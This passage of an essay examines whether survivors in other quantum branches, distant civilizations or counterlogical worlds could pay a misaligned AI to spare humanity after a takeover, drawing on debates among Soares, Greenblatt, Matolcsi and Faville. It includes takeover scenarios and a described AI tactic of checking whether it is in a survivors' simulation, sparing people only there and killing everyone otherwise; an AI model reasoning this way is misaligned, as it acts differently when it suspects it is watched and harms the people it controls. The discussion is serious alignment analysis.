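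B also takes more than one decision, because a worldwide halt needs many governments to agree and keep their agreement for years. Chance could make one president favor a halt in a few percent of branches but produce an actual halt in very few of them.

### Whether the exchange is worth making

Even if the coin works as intended, it doesn't raise the average chance of alignment. A commenter illustrated this with a choice about whether to speed up American AI research, in which one option carries a 98% risk of catastrophe, the other carries none, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing by either an ordinary coin or a quantum coin gives an average risk of 49%. The quantum coin guarantees that half of the branches survive, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe in half of them from 49% to 98%. The commenter suggested that if it is good in itself for humanity to survive somewhere, it may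 be equally bad in itself for humanity to die somewhere.

Sempere compared the choice to a runaway trolley heading for your family, where you might care a little about saving at least one person, apart from how many you save. Others don't share this preference. A commenter on the 2019 post asked why the certain death of one of two koalas should be better than a 50% chance that both die. One reply was that such intuitions often assume the animals live in two connected rooms, so survivors in one can repopulate the other.

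*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio*, an earlier post, calculated what such a door would be worth. In its example, you are tied to a trolley track in ten identical universes. One button has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten. The other uses a quantum generator to stop it in exactly one. Each button saves one life on average. Now suppose you are a surgeon who could revive your other selves if you reached them, and the probability that people can travel between universes is p. The quantum button then saves 1 + 9p lives on average, so it is the better choice unless using it sacrifices more than 9p lives.

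Nobody knows how to travel between branches, but a payment to misaligned AIs would achieve some of what the surgeon does. It also answers a general argument against randomizing, which is that a random mix of options can't do better on average than the best option in it. A commenter made this argument in response to *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. That post supposes that every earlier civilization in the universe destroyed itself through the same reasonable-looking mistake. A new civilization that reasons equally well will repeat the mistake, so the post recommends acting at random. If 100 civilizations have perished, about seven random two-way choices would give at best a 1% chance of escape. The commenter later withdrew the objection for cases where many civilizations must adopt the same policy without knowing who went first.

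Under the bargain, survivors can secure safety for other branches only above the threshold share. The benefit is therefore not proportional to the share of branches following each option, contrary to what the objection assumes. A small share of branches following B can be worth far more than the successes in those branches.

The 0.02 percentage points lost with ten coins amount to about 1.6 million expected deaths among eight billion people if the bargain fails. Let r be the chance that AIs accept the bargain, and let v be the value of a branch where an AI spares the Earth, as a fraction of the value of one where humans keep control. Leaving aside the small payment, the coins are worthwhile if r × v is greater than about one in 2,000. Someone who cares mostly about the people now alive might put v close to 1, so even a very doubtful bargain would justify the coins. If v is 1%, r must be greater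 than about 5%. A total utilitarian, for whom one planet has almost no value compared with 10<sup>21</sup> stars, should follow A everywhere.

The 2025 post disagrees about total utilitarians, at least those who also care about suffering. Misaligned AIs might simulate enormous numbers of miserable lives, perhaps to study possible histories, and could reduce the misery while giving up very little. A few survivors could offer them resources in return for doing so. This would make v much higher, but it depends on a further guess about what the AIs would do.

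Following a plan that is probably wrong is also disturbing. If A is right, as it probably is, people in the branches that follow B lose control of their AI because of a coin flip. The bargain offers them some protection, since in that case 99.9% of branches would succeed and could compensate the AI for sparing them while giving up very little.

### When a deliberate coin helps

The example assumed that one of the two strategies must work. Suppose instead there is a 15% chance that only A works, a 5% chance that only B works and an 80% chance that neither does. If everyone follows A, there is an 85% chance that nobody can pay. The coins reduce this to 80%. They can't help in the cases that worry Soares most, where no available plan would succeed.

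B doesn't have to succeed every time, however. If ten coin flips assign one branch in 1,024 to B and only 1% of those branches carry it out successfully, about one branch in 100,000 survives, which is about ten times the one-in-a-million threshold. Deliberate randomization is therefore most useful when a neglected strategy has a fair chance of being right, depends on different facts from the favored strategy, and would rarely be tried through noise alone.

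*Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* applies the idea to charity. A donor could use a quantum random number to choose one alignment organization to receive a whole sum, instead of dividing it among several in every branch. This may be better even on average if each organization needs the whole sum to achieve anything. A commenter on Sempere's proposal similarly argued, using invented units of progress, that if saving the world takes 500 units, a 1% chance of 501 is better than a guaranteed 409. An ordinary lottery, or simply picking one organization, would also concentrate the money, but the quantum method ensures that every organization gets it in some branch.

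### What institutions would have to do

In a small precedent, Sempere reports that ESPR, a summer program for students, used quantum randomness to decide some of its admissions, probably in 2019. An admissions office controls its own decisions and can easily act on either result, but no institution has that kind of control over the world's AI strategy.

The governments and companies involved would first have to agree on two complete plans and prepare both early enough for B to make a difference. In a branch where the coins select B but there is no workable treaty, inspectors or money, they will probably return to A. If one company tossed the coins alone and stopped its research, its competitors would carry on, so the branch would still be following A, with one company fewer.

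They would then need a generator everyone trusts. A commenter on the charity proposal guessed, without giving a source, that most of the output of a free online generator comes from heat rather than from a clean quantum event. Several governments could each measure ten quantum bits of their own and combine them. For each of the ten positions, they would record heads if an odd number of governments had measured a one. As long as one government's bits are honest, independent of the others and truly quantum, the result will be honest and truly quantum too. Publishing the procedure would also give a future AI evidence of how many branches had drawn B.

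The most difficult step is following through after the toss, and the same commenter doubted that people would accept a result they didn't want. In one branch in 1,024, governments would have to abandon a plan with a 60% chance of success for one with a 40% chance. Breaking the agreement would make their own citizens safer, and the people who benefit from keeping it live in other branches. This is the same problem the updateless agent faces, except that a whole population is at stake.

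These branches would all contain the same leaders, laws and voters, facing the same temptation for the same reasons, so they would probably nearly all comply with the agreement or nearly all refuse. If the agreement were too weak to hold in one branch, it would probably fail in the rest, leaving almost no one to pay the AI. By contrast, if each branch independently had a 1% chance of complying, there would be enough survivors.

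## Distant civilizations as payers in place of branches

If space is large enough, our own universe contains other civilizations that aligned their AI but are too far away to ever exchange signals with us. They could offer to pay for humanity's survival, and an AI that values paperclips wherever they are could accept on the same terms it would accept from another branch. Copies of our civilization would be willing to pay, but most of them would also fail to align their AI. Aliens might succeed more often, but they have less reason to care about us.

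### Copies of Earth in ordinary space

Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, derives the existence of copies of Earth from two assumptions: space is infinite, and matter fills it fairly evenly. A region the size of our observable universe has room for about 10<sup>115</sup> protons. If each position is either full or empty, there are 2 to the power of 10<sup>115</sup> possible arrangements, which is a finite number. In an infinite space where random fluctuations set the starting conditions, every arrangement therefore occurs again somewhere.

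By Tegmark's crude estimate, the distance in meters to your nearest exact copy is a 1 followed by 10<sup>29</sup> zeros. The distance to the nearest copy of everything within 100 light-years of us, whose inhabitants would have the same experiences as us for the next century, is a 1 followed by about 10<sup>91</sup> zeros. He thinks your nearest copy is probably much closer than the first estimate, because planets form and life evolves by similar processes everywhere.

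Observations support the assumption that matter is spread evenly on large scales. Galaxy surveys show that the mass inside a sphere with a radius of about a billion light-years varies by only around 1% from place to place. The evidence for infinite space is weaker. Radiation left over from the big bang shows no sign that space curves back on itself, but a finite space would look the same if it were large enough. Tegmark considers infinite space the simplest model that fits the data.

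Copies of Earth elsewhere in space don't depend on the many-worlds interpretation. Someone who believes that each measurement has a single outcome can still believe that a measurement comes out one way here and another way on a distant copy of Earth.

Aguirre and Tegmark (2010), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, calculated how often each outcome would occur among such copies. They imagine identical experimenters, each measuring a particle that has probability p of giving the result "up". With N experimenters, the total measure of all the cases in which the fraction of "up" results differs from p by more than ε is at most

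2e<sup>−2ε²N</sup>.

For a million experimenters and a difference of one percentage point, that is less than 3 × 10<sup>−87</sup>. It goes to zero as N grows without limit. Outcomes therefore occur among the copies in the same proportions as among branches, whether or not the wavefunction collapses. Aguirre and Tegmark used a single quantum measurement to decide whose name came first on their paper, and note that readers in exactly half of the otherwise indistinguishable worlds see the names in the order we do.

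The argument assumes that we can ignore any part of the wavefunction with zero measure, which is close to assuming that measure works like probability. It also relies on an infinite space that quantum processes may themselves have created, and Aguirre and Tegmark leave open how to avoid this circularity. The argument doesn't need infinitely many copies, though, and they point out that the exceptions are already negligible in a finite space with enough copies.

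### Why more copies don't improve the odds

Given these proportions, having more copies of Earth does not help. Suppose that one in a trillion branches from today succeeds, and that some region of space contains 10<sup>30</sup> exact copies of today's Earth. About 10<sup>18</sup> of them will align their AI, and nearly 10<sup>30</sup> will fail and need rescuing. If the survivors give 1% of what they own, the payment available for each failure is 10<sup>−14</sup> of a universe, a millionth of Matolcsi's upper estimate of what an AI loses from a year's delay. Doubling the size of the region would double both survivors and failures, so the payment for each failure would stay the same.

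Exact copies make the bargain possible without many-worlds, but they can't make it affordable because they don't change q, the share that succeeds.

Copies that differ from Earth in ways nobody has noticed are more useful. The asteroid with a 20% chance of missing would hit nearly all exact copies of Earth or nearly none. But there are also planets where people have the same memories and the same poor measurements, while the asteroid is on a slightly different course. If the astronomers' estimate is good, the asteroid misses about 20% of those planets.

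So when we don't know a physical fact that history has already settled, that fact may actually differ among people who know exactly what we know. Soares's doubts about how open the public is to argument and how sensibly governments would respond may be partly of this kind. Survivors on distant planets like these would remember the same friends and fears as people here, so they would have strong reasons to pay. Under many-worlds, there are also similar near-copies of us in branches that separated long ago and happen to look like ours.

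Near-copies can't help with ignorance about logic, because the answer is the same on every planet.

### Aliens who face the same facts

Aliens can't change the facts about alignment either, but they may be better able to handle them. A species that lives for centuries might be more patient about a dangerous technology. Another might form a single government before it builds computers, or find cheap computing much harder to develop than mathematics.

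The earlier model of difficulty and luck shows how much this could help. In it, our civilization completes ten years' worth of safety research on average, with a standard deviation of two years between branches. Suppose alien civilizations also average ten years' worth, but with a standard deviation of five years because they differ in biology, history and institutions.

| Research that alignment requires | Human branches from today that succeed | Alien civilizations that succeed |
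|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 99.4% | 84% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.3% |
| 30 years | 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 in 32,000 |
| 40 years | 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> | 1 in a billion |

The aliens are no better than us on average, but their greater variety alone raises the success rate from one in 10<sup>23</sup> to one in 32,000, well above the one-in-a-million threshold for a 1% payment. At 40 years, even this much variety isn't enough to reach the threshold. Having a million times as many alien civilizations would change nothing in the table.

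Variety also has a drawback. If alignment takes only five years of research, 16% of the aliens fail, compared with 0.6% of our branches, so humanity would mostly be paying to rescue others.

The standard deviation of five years is invented, and the true spread may be narrower than differences in alien biology suggest. On any planet, the first to build a powerful AI will probably come from whichever society industrialized early, accumulated the most capital and moved fastest. Competition may therefore select for haste whatever the species' biology.

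### Three planets that insure one another

In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Greenblatt turned the idea of alien payers into an insurance pool. His example has three inhabited planets of equal measure and nothing else. The inhabitants of each give themselves a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and would pay up to a thousandth of everything they might later own to avoid being killed. They agree that those who keep control will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare their makers, provided those makers would have paid too.

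If the risks are independent, all three planets fail one time in eight, so the pool cuts each population's chance of dying from 50% to 12.5%. Even if only one planet succeeds and has to divide its thousandth between two AIs, each AI receives 50,000 times what it loses from a year's delay, using Matolcsi's upper estimate of that loss.

Now suppose that one logical fact determines whether all three succeed or fail. Half the time they all succeed and nobody needs the insurance, and the other half they all fail and nobody can pay it. Each population still has a 50% chance of dying, the same as without the pool.

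The real situation may lie between these cases. The third column of the table covers a case with an even chance that a logical fact decides everything, and independent risks otherwise.

| Planets in the pool | All fail if risks are independent | All fail if there is an even chance of a shared fate | All fail if fates are always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31% | 50% |
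| 10 | 0.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 25% | 50% |

Going from one planet to ten helps a lot if the risks are independent. But if there is an even chance that all the planets share the same fate, it removes only half the danger, and adding more planets can't remove the rest. Similarly, an insurer that covers a whole coast against hurricanes doesn't become safer by insuring more houses there.

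Greenblatt assumed independent risks to keep the example simple. For humanity, he imagined a much larger pool of civilizations that seem about as competent as ours, and he expected their fates to be correlated. But he thought the correlation was imperfect, which is why he expected more than 0.1% of them to keep control even in the worst tenth of cases. (Whether members could leave the pool after discovering that their own odds are good is a separate question.)

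It would be enough for 0.1% of civilizations to survive. Each survivor would have to cover 999 failures, which would take about one part in 100,000 of its resources in total. That is 100 times Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million, but a hundredth of what the inhabitants of the three planets would pay.

Soares answered that the failures might be "hypercorrelated". If dath ilan could handle alignment and Earth is nowhere near handling it, he argued, a pool of aliens who look as badly prepared as we do is hardly better than a pool of human branches from the last 12,000 years. His summary of the whole scheme was that premiums are high and failures are correlated.

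Greenblatt's way of choosing members strengthens this objection. He picked civilizations that resemble ours in apparent competence, which removes much of the variation that could have let some of them succeed. In the model above, 0.1% of aliens still succeed when alignment takes about 25 years of research, but not when it takes 30. A pool that included the most careful civilizations anywhere would do better, though they would need a reason to join.

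### What evolved life could pay

Greenblatt also made a simpler estimate that doesn't depend on a formal agreement. Suppose that evolved life of any kind, as opposed to misaligned AI, controls 1% of the universe by measure. If it spends a millionth of its resources on saving other species from their AIs, the total payment is

1% × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

of the universe, which he said "gets you a lot". It is also, by coincidence, exactly Matolcsi's upper estimate of what AIs lose from a year's delay. The offer would therefore only just break even, with nothing left over for an AI that doubts whether the payment will come.

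Elsewhere in the discussion, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, but thought rescue might be affordable even if the figure were one in 1,000. The table applies the same one-in-a-million payment to each figure.

| Share that evolved life controls | Payment compared with a loss of 10<sup>−8</sup> | Payment compared with a loss of 10<sup>−12</sup> |
|---|---|---|
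| 50% | 50 times | 500,000 times |
| 1% | About equal | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | One-tenth | 1,000 times |

The last column uses the low end of another participant's guess about how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. If that guess is right, aliens could offer enough to save humanity even at 0.1%. If the AI's loss from sparing humanity is nearer to Matolcsi's upper limit, the aliens would have to be more generous or more numerous relative to the failures.

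Soares restated the scheme on less favorable terms, in which one civilization in a thousand survives and pays a millionth of its resources, and the AI demands a thousandfold markup for distance, fees and competing offers. Humanity then receives a trillionth of the universe, or about two billion stars. But Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose ten thousand times as much, so the payment might be enough to get people a comfortable simulation but not an undisturbed Earth.

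He was willing to assume that evolved life succeeds 1% of the time, but he doubted that it would spend even a millionth of its resources on strangers. Survivors could find better uses for their insurance money in other branches of their own civilization. His example is a successful civilization that once contained a few rogues who might have launched an AI before it was ready. The survivors could probably work out exactly what that AI would have wanted, and buy protection for the branches where the rogues launched it. He expected such opportunities to use up the budget before anyone noticed us.

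Greenblatt agreed that a civilization has a clearer reason to pay for itself, or for others much like it, than for aliens in general. But he still thought a broad agreement made sense for anyone who didn't yet know how competent their own civilization was.

Soares worried that even generous aliens would pay for something like freedom and a budget of wishes for each person, and that many people wouldn't survive having their wishes granted. Other aliens might outbid the generous ones because they wanted humans for some ritual. Greenblatt was less concerned about that if people survived as digital copies, since the AI could sell the same copy to several buyers. He estimated that running the copies decently would take far less than 10<sup>−25</sup> of the universe's resources.

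### Similar decisions and similar mistakes

Parties who never meet also need a reason to expect each other to keep an agreement. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality", now also called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Suppose you are deciding whether to help people whose values differ from yours. In a large enough universe, distant people with those values are deciding whether to help people with yours. If you reason alike, your choice to help is evidence that they will help too, and you both end up better off.

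*Implications of ECL* considers separately whether the decisions of other humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs might be linked to ours in this way, and it puts the most weight on people who think about the argument as we do. Its rough guess is that our choice is at least 10% as much evidence about the choices of people with different values as about the choices of people who share our values. Its author would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give the values of a random alien species more than half the weight of our own. A link between human and AI decisions seems less likely than a link between humans.

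Large numbers do help here. A decision may be only slight evidence about what any one distant alien will do, but there may be so many aliens that their combined response outweighs that of your exact duplicates. This makes the aliens more willing to cooperate, but it doesn't increase how many of them survive.

According to *Implications of ECL*, a misaligned AI that accepts the argument might give people a utopia the size of a solar system, but only if some distant actors specifically value preserving civilizations like ours above other uses of the same resources. If the AI's decisions are linked mainly to those of other misaligned AIs, its partners will want things like paperclips, gold obelisks and corkscrews, and their cooperation could be very successful and still leave no room for people.

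The best partners would reason as we do about cooperation but do better than us at alignment. Those two qualities may not often go together. The more a civilization resembles ours in its institutions and habits of thought, the more we can infer about its decision to pay from ours, and about its chances at alignment from our failure. Very different aliens are less likely to share our mistakes but harder to predict. A civilization could still have both qualities, because the argument for mutual help is short and abstract, while success at alignment may depend on patience, politics and years of technical work.

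Estimates of how likely such trades are to save humanity vary widely. One commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gave humanity a 30% chance of largely surviving a misaligned AI through some kind of insurance trade, if nothing that took fewer resources had already saved it, and a 15% chance through something resembling ECL. Soares expected insurance to matter very little compared with a more ordinary transaction.

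### Selling humanity to nearby aliens

After Matolcsi persuaded him that simulators don't need to guess which civilizations are real, Soares argued that a simple sale could replace the whole scheme. Instead of secretly testing an AI and paying it two stars for giving one to its makers, aliens could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers a second star. The AI would only have to expect that somebody will want to buy, so that it keeps copies of the people it replaces.

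Buyers within reach have several advantages over distant ones. The AI doesn't have to predict the behavior of anyone it can never observe, and an AI that cares only about its own surroundings can still collect the payment. The buyers can also inspect what they are buying. And the AI doesn't lose a year, because it can scan people's brains, turn the Earth into a factory, and use almost no resources to store the scans until a buyer arrives.

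For the same reasons, a sale gives people much less than Matolcsi wanted, which was for everyone to go on living on Earth. Soares also thought that the buyers would mostly act for their own reasons. When humans say they would rescue doomed aliens and befriend them, they rarely make this conditional on whether the aliens would have done the same. Their motive seems closer to kindness than to trade, and aliens with different tastes may want to do something else with us. He concluded that any future we got this way would probably be strange rather than nice, though he conceded that the share of aliens honoring an agreement is "not vanishingly small".

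A pool of distant civilizations works just as well if they are 10<sup>100</sup> light-years apart, but a sale requires a buyer the AI can meet, so only the sale depends on how common aliens are.

In an encouraging 2021 paper, the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors argue that humans have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that the best explanation is that "grabby" civilizations are spreading through space and will eventually leave no room for new ones to evolve. Their model implies that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and that each will come to control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. An AI that expanded from Earth would then have neighbors on every side. A rough estimate in *Implications of ECL* also implies plenty of neighbors, because if humanity never expanded, aliens would eventually fill about two thirds of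 the space that humanity could have reached first.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord were less hopeful in 2018. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying a series of factors, such as the number of suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. Some of those factors are uncertain by dozens of powers of ten, so using a single best guess for each gives a misleading total. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead used the full range of uncertainty and took into account that nobody has seen aliens. They found a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, no other civilization there could pay an AI from Earth to spare us unless one arose later.

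The two results start from different evidence, and Hanson's depends heavily on whether our early arrival needs explaining. Together they suggest that a sale is possible but far from assured. Matolcsi wants successful civilizations to run their own simulations as well as pay misaligned AIs to spare doomed aliens, partly in case an AI finds no friendly aliens within reach.

Even if neighboring civilizations are common, the same facts about alignment apply to all of them. If alignment is too hard for nearly every species, nearly all the civilizations that meet our AI will be misaligned AIs themselves. They might still buy records of humanity, perhaps to study how other AIs come about, but they would have no particular reason to revive anyone.

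## Trade when logic has already settled the outcome

Every version of the bargain so far has needed real survivors, in other branches or on distant planets, but there may be almost none. If alignment is hard enough, nearly every civilization at our stage fails, whatever its history or biology, and using a quantum coin to choose between plans doesn't help because none of the plans work. The only people who could then pay a misaligned AI to spare humanity are counterlogical payers, who would exist only if some logical fact were different.

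Some writers on decision theory think a rational agent might trade with people who could never have existed, for much the same reason that it might honor a bet on a coin that has already landed against it.

### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the best-known version of the earlier bet with a predictor and a coin. An honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about the bet before the toss, so you could not commit to paying in advance, and you will never meet Omega again.

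Paying now simply costs you $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. One reader defended this choice by imagining that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had given you nothing, because you would have refused on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Another reader was unconvinced. The coin has in fact landed tails, there will be no second game, and handing over $100 brings the $10,000 no closer.

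The value of paying also depends on who else might be making offers. A third reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about one in three. In the original puzzle, Omega has already appeared, so you can reasonably ignore No-mega. A misaligned AI has met neither, so it has to guess who would reward it and for what.

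In a postscript, Nesov considered a coin that lands the same way in all but a tiny share of branches, which is close to how Soares thinks of alignment. With a fair quantum coin, your counterparts in half of the branches, by measure, receive $10,000, so anyone who cares about them has an ordinary reason to pay. If the coin was almost certain to land tails, hardly any counterparts receive the money.

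### When the coin is a digit of pi

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. This is a logical coin, a bet settled by an unknown logical fact, so only one outcome was ever possible.

For someone who doesn't know the digit, the expected values are the same as before. But if the digit is even, nobody in any branch receives the prize.

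| What settles the toss | Who receives the prize if you lose | Who would pay the AI in a similar bargain |
|---|---|---|
| A quantum event | Your counterparts in half of the measure | Survivors in other branches |
| A coin practically bound to land tails | Your counterparts in a tiny share of the measure | A few extremely lucky survivors |
| A digit of pi | Nobody | Counterlogical payers |

Omega's prediction is also harder to define. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done after finding that it was even. But if you calculate correctly, you can't find that an odd digit is even, so the question may have no answer. Omega could instead predict what you would do if someone told you that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, because Omega only has to run your reasoning on a different input. This approach helps less with an agent that can check the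 digit for itself in a fraction of a second.

In the usual argument for paying, an AI writes a program to play the game on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program will pay when asked. Writing a program that pays is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Since the AI considers odd and even equally likely, it should accept. It therefore writes a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

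*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the problem that an agent too limited to calculate the digit should agree to pay, while one that finds the answer obvious seemingly should refuse. Yet the limited agent wouldn't want to build a successor that refuses.

The workshop notes build on a problem that Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, posed in 2012. Suppose you are a paperclip maximizer, and because the millionth digit of pi is odd, you control a universe that can hold either 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. Had the digit been even, a staple maximizer would have controlled a universe that could hold either 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples. The staple maximizer now asks you to hand over your universe, because the two of you would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. Dai asked how far the principle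 of honoring such deals extends, since it might even cover deals you would have made before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Probabilities for statements nobody has proved

To agree on such a deal, the two sides need probabilities for statements that logic already makes true or false. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, as though everyone knew all the digits of pi. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces the problem by asking for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, the same one that Armstrong's doomsday machine depends on. Nobody can calculate it, but giving each possible value a 10% chance is clearly more sensible than giving seven a 90% chance.

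In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues described logical induction, an algorithm that produces sensible probabilities of this kind. It works like a betting market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The traders are simple programs, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

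If the market kept pricing shares in "this digit is a seven" at 90 cents across a long series of distant digits, a trader could get rich by selling them. The price therefore has to move toward 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better. Once a statement is proved, its price approaches $1.

Logical induction can therefore supply the odds that two parties would need before either has worked out the answer. It doesn't determine when an agent should keep acting on those odds once the answer is known. The agent could decide using the market's prices from some early day, but the theory doesn't specify which day. Prices from a very early day are nearly arbitrary and may even be wrong about simple arithmetic. By a late enough day, the prices already reflect the digit's actual value.

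Logical induction also doesn't specify what else would be different if a false statement were true. Someone who wants to trade with counterlogical payers has to know what those payers would own and want in a world where alignment is easier than it really is.

### The smoker who wants insurance

Greenblatt's example of an insurance pool of three planets, which he gave in the comments on Matolcsi's essay, led him and Soares to logical coins. Soares accepted that the planets would want the pool if they had no other options, but objected that the competent ones could think a little longer, discover that their odds were good, and leave. He compared this to cancer insurance, which people don't buy alongside a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor "the size of a grapefruit" in his throat. The smoker might argue that everyone would have joined before knowing who had a tumor, but the others could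 reply that they don't smoke, and he would have to rely on charity.

Greenblatt answered that leaving the pool was like refusing to pay Omega after looking up the 20th digit of pi, which many people know by heart. He imagined that each planet could find out, just by thinking, whether its chance of losing control was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. While all of them still put it at 50%, each would prefer to make the deal before working out the answer.

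Greenblatt added that the smoker could have joined at age ten, before starting to smoke. If every child had a one-in-ten chance of one day owning a galaxy, many would promise a millionth of it in return for very good health insurance in case they didn't. Some people do buy life insurance early for similar reasons. He blamed the lack of broader schemes on irrationality, legal problems and adverse selection, in which people who expect to make a claim are the most eager to join.

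If Greenblatt is right, competent civilizations should stay in the pool after learning that they are competent. But such civilizations have to exist, and he assumed that more than 0.1% of comparable civilizations would survive even in unfavorable cases. In his argument, being updateless about logic only has to stop real survivors from backing out, but it would have to do much more if there were almost no survivors.

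### The price of ignoring what you know

Soares accepts updatelessness for ordinary facts. His example was Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift to town in return for money from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can predict whether the hitchhiker will keep the promise to pay. When Soares imagines refusing at the cash machine, he imagines having died in the desert. He would pay for that reason, not because he had committed himself to it. He thought nobody yet had a good account of how to extend this reasoning to logical facts.

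He argued that with a logical coin and a naive predictor, your best policy is to calculate the digit and pay only if the situation can't be real. If the digit is odd, the predictor simulates you being asked for $100 in a world where the digit is supposedly even. Your simulated self calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, concludes that it is in a simulation and agrees to pay. You then collect $10,000. If the digit is even, your calculation confirms that the request is real and you refuse.

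A misaligned AI could use the same trick. If it calculates that alignment is hard, it concludes that its takeover is real and kills everyone. If it calculates that alignment is easy, it suspects that it is in a simulation run by survivors, so it spares everyone there and collects the reward. Survivors who only watched what simulated AIs did would be rewarding an AI that never spares real people. They would have to make sure its decision didn't depend on how hard alignment was.

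Soares therefore suggested thinking of Omega as offering to pay you for making a decision that is logically independent of some fact. You can learn the fact, as long as it doesn't affect what you do. You should accept if the payment is worth more to you than using the fact would be. In Nesov's bet, using the digit would save you $100 half the time, or $50 on average, while ignoring it brings in $5,000 on average. The offer is therefore well worth accepting, unless you suspect that someone picked the digit to cheat you.

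He thought a civilization's competence was a different kind of fact, because it is tied to how well the civilization reasons about anything. As he understood Greenblatt's policy, each member would give up a millionth of its resources, on condition that its reasons for joining didn't depend on its competence and weren't "particularly skilled or adept." He compared this to a contract that is void if you try to read the fine print. A competent civilization, he argued, would suspect that the others were trying to cheat it and would look for better insurance, so nearly everyone who signed would be about as doomed as we are. He admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive.

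Greenblatt replied that nobody had to be fooled. Soares himself gave humanity roughly a 15% chance of keeping control, so our civilization might turn out to be the competent one that pays for the others. Before the outcome is known, we would therefore have a good chance of paying into the pool as well as a large chance of claiming from it. But if logical facts decide nearly everything, the 15% is the chance that nearly all comparable civilizations survive. If hardly any do, the AI would have to spare humanity in return for a payment that it might have received but never will.

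### An aligned AI as the trader

James Faville, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale suffering, argued that many AIs would accept such a payment. He thought Soares and Greenblatt had sometimes confused who would make the trade. People today can't make their decisions depend on those of aliens, and they can't rescue anyone. In his view, the trader would be the aligned AI that humanity would build if it succeeded at alignment, even if the logical facts rule out that success.

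Soares estimates about an 85% chance that this AI exists in no branch. Faville agreed that anyone who wants insurance may insist on partners who really exist, since they want to be safe in whichever world turns out to be real. But an AI that always benefits from more resources can accept the risk of giving something up for a partner that never existed, much as someone who agrees to pay Omega accepts the risk of losing $100.

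Faville thought such an AI would have two reasons to take the risk. Partners desperate to survive, as many humans are, would offer very attractive terms, and an AI willing to deal with partners who may not exist would have far more offers to choose from. He expected the terms to be good enough to justify the risk very often.

He also answered Soares's objection about competence, saying that a civilization's competence may well be linked to how its members think, but that he saw no reason for it to be linked to how their aligned AI thinks.

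In Faville's account, two kinds of fact determine whether a civilization succeeds. The physical facts are its history, down to the arrangement of its atoms. The logical facts that people don't already know determine what sort of AI a civilization with that history is likely to build. Either kind reveals little without the other. He proposed that traders take account of all the physical facts up to some cutoff, late enough to include the people alive today, but ignore some of the logical facts they would need to work out whether the civilization succeeds. He saw ignoring those logical facts as much like ignoring a digit of pi.

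The misaligned AI would then discount the payment by the probability that the payer exists, as judged without the forbidden facts. Faville assumes 15% for simplicity. The actual share of successful branches, which might be 2<sup>−75</sup> or less, no longer matters. The earlier condition for a worthwhile trade keeps its form, with the credence P in place of the branch share q:

fP ≥ c(1 − P).

If sparing humanity takes 10<sup>−8</sup> of the AI's resources and P is 15%, those proposing the trade need to offer about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of their own. That is within Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million. If the AI used a branch share of 2<sup>−75</sup> instead of P, they would have to offer nearly 400 trillion universes.

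Soares had argued that civilizations would find better uses for their insurance money. Faville thought this mattered less for an AI that trades for profit, since it could use its expected gains from this deal in later deals with other updateless agents. Even so, he saw several ways the trade could fail:

- The AI might have a better offer that demands all its resources at once.
- Finding a suitable partner might cost more than the trade is worth, although he thought this was a problem for aliens rather than for an AI built on Earth.
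- The AI might object to sparing humanity so strongly that no payment makes up for it.
- The aligned AI might place so many restrictions on how the other AI uses the payment that it loses much of its value.

Faville was the commenter who estimated a 30% chance of survival through an insurance trade. That guess covers insurance in general, so he could be less confident in counterlogical payers alone.

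### What either side actually receives

If humans survive in some branches and misaligned AIs take over in others, both sides gain something real from a trade. If a logical fact alone settles the outcome, only one side exists. When alignment is hard, AIs take over in every branch and spare their makers in return for paperclips that nobody makes. When it is easy, humans survive in every branch, and the paperclips they make rescue nobody. The trade benefits both sides only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know whether alignment is hard.

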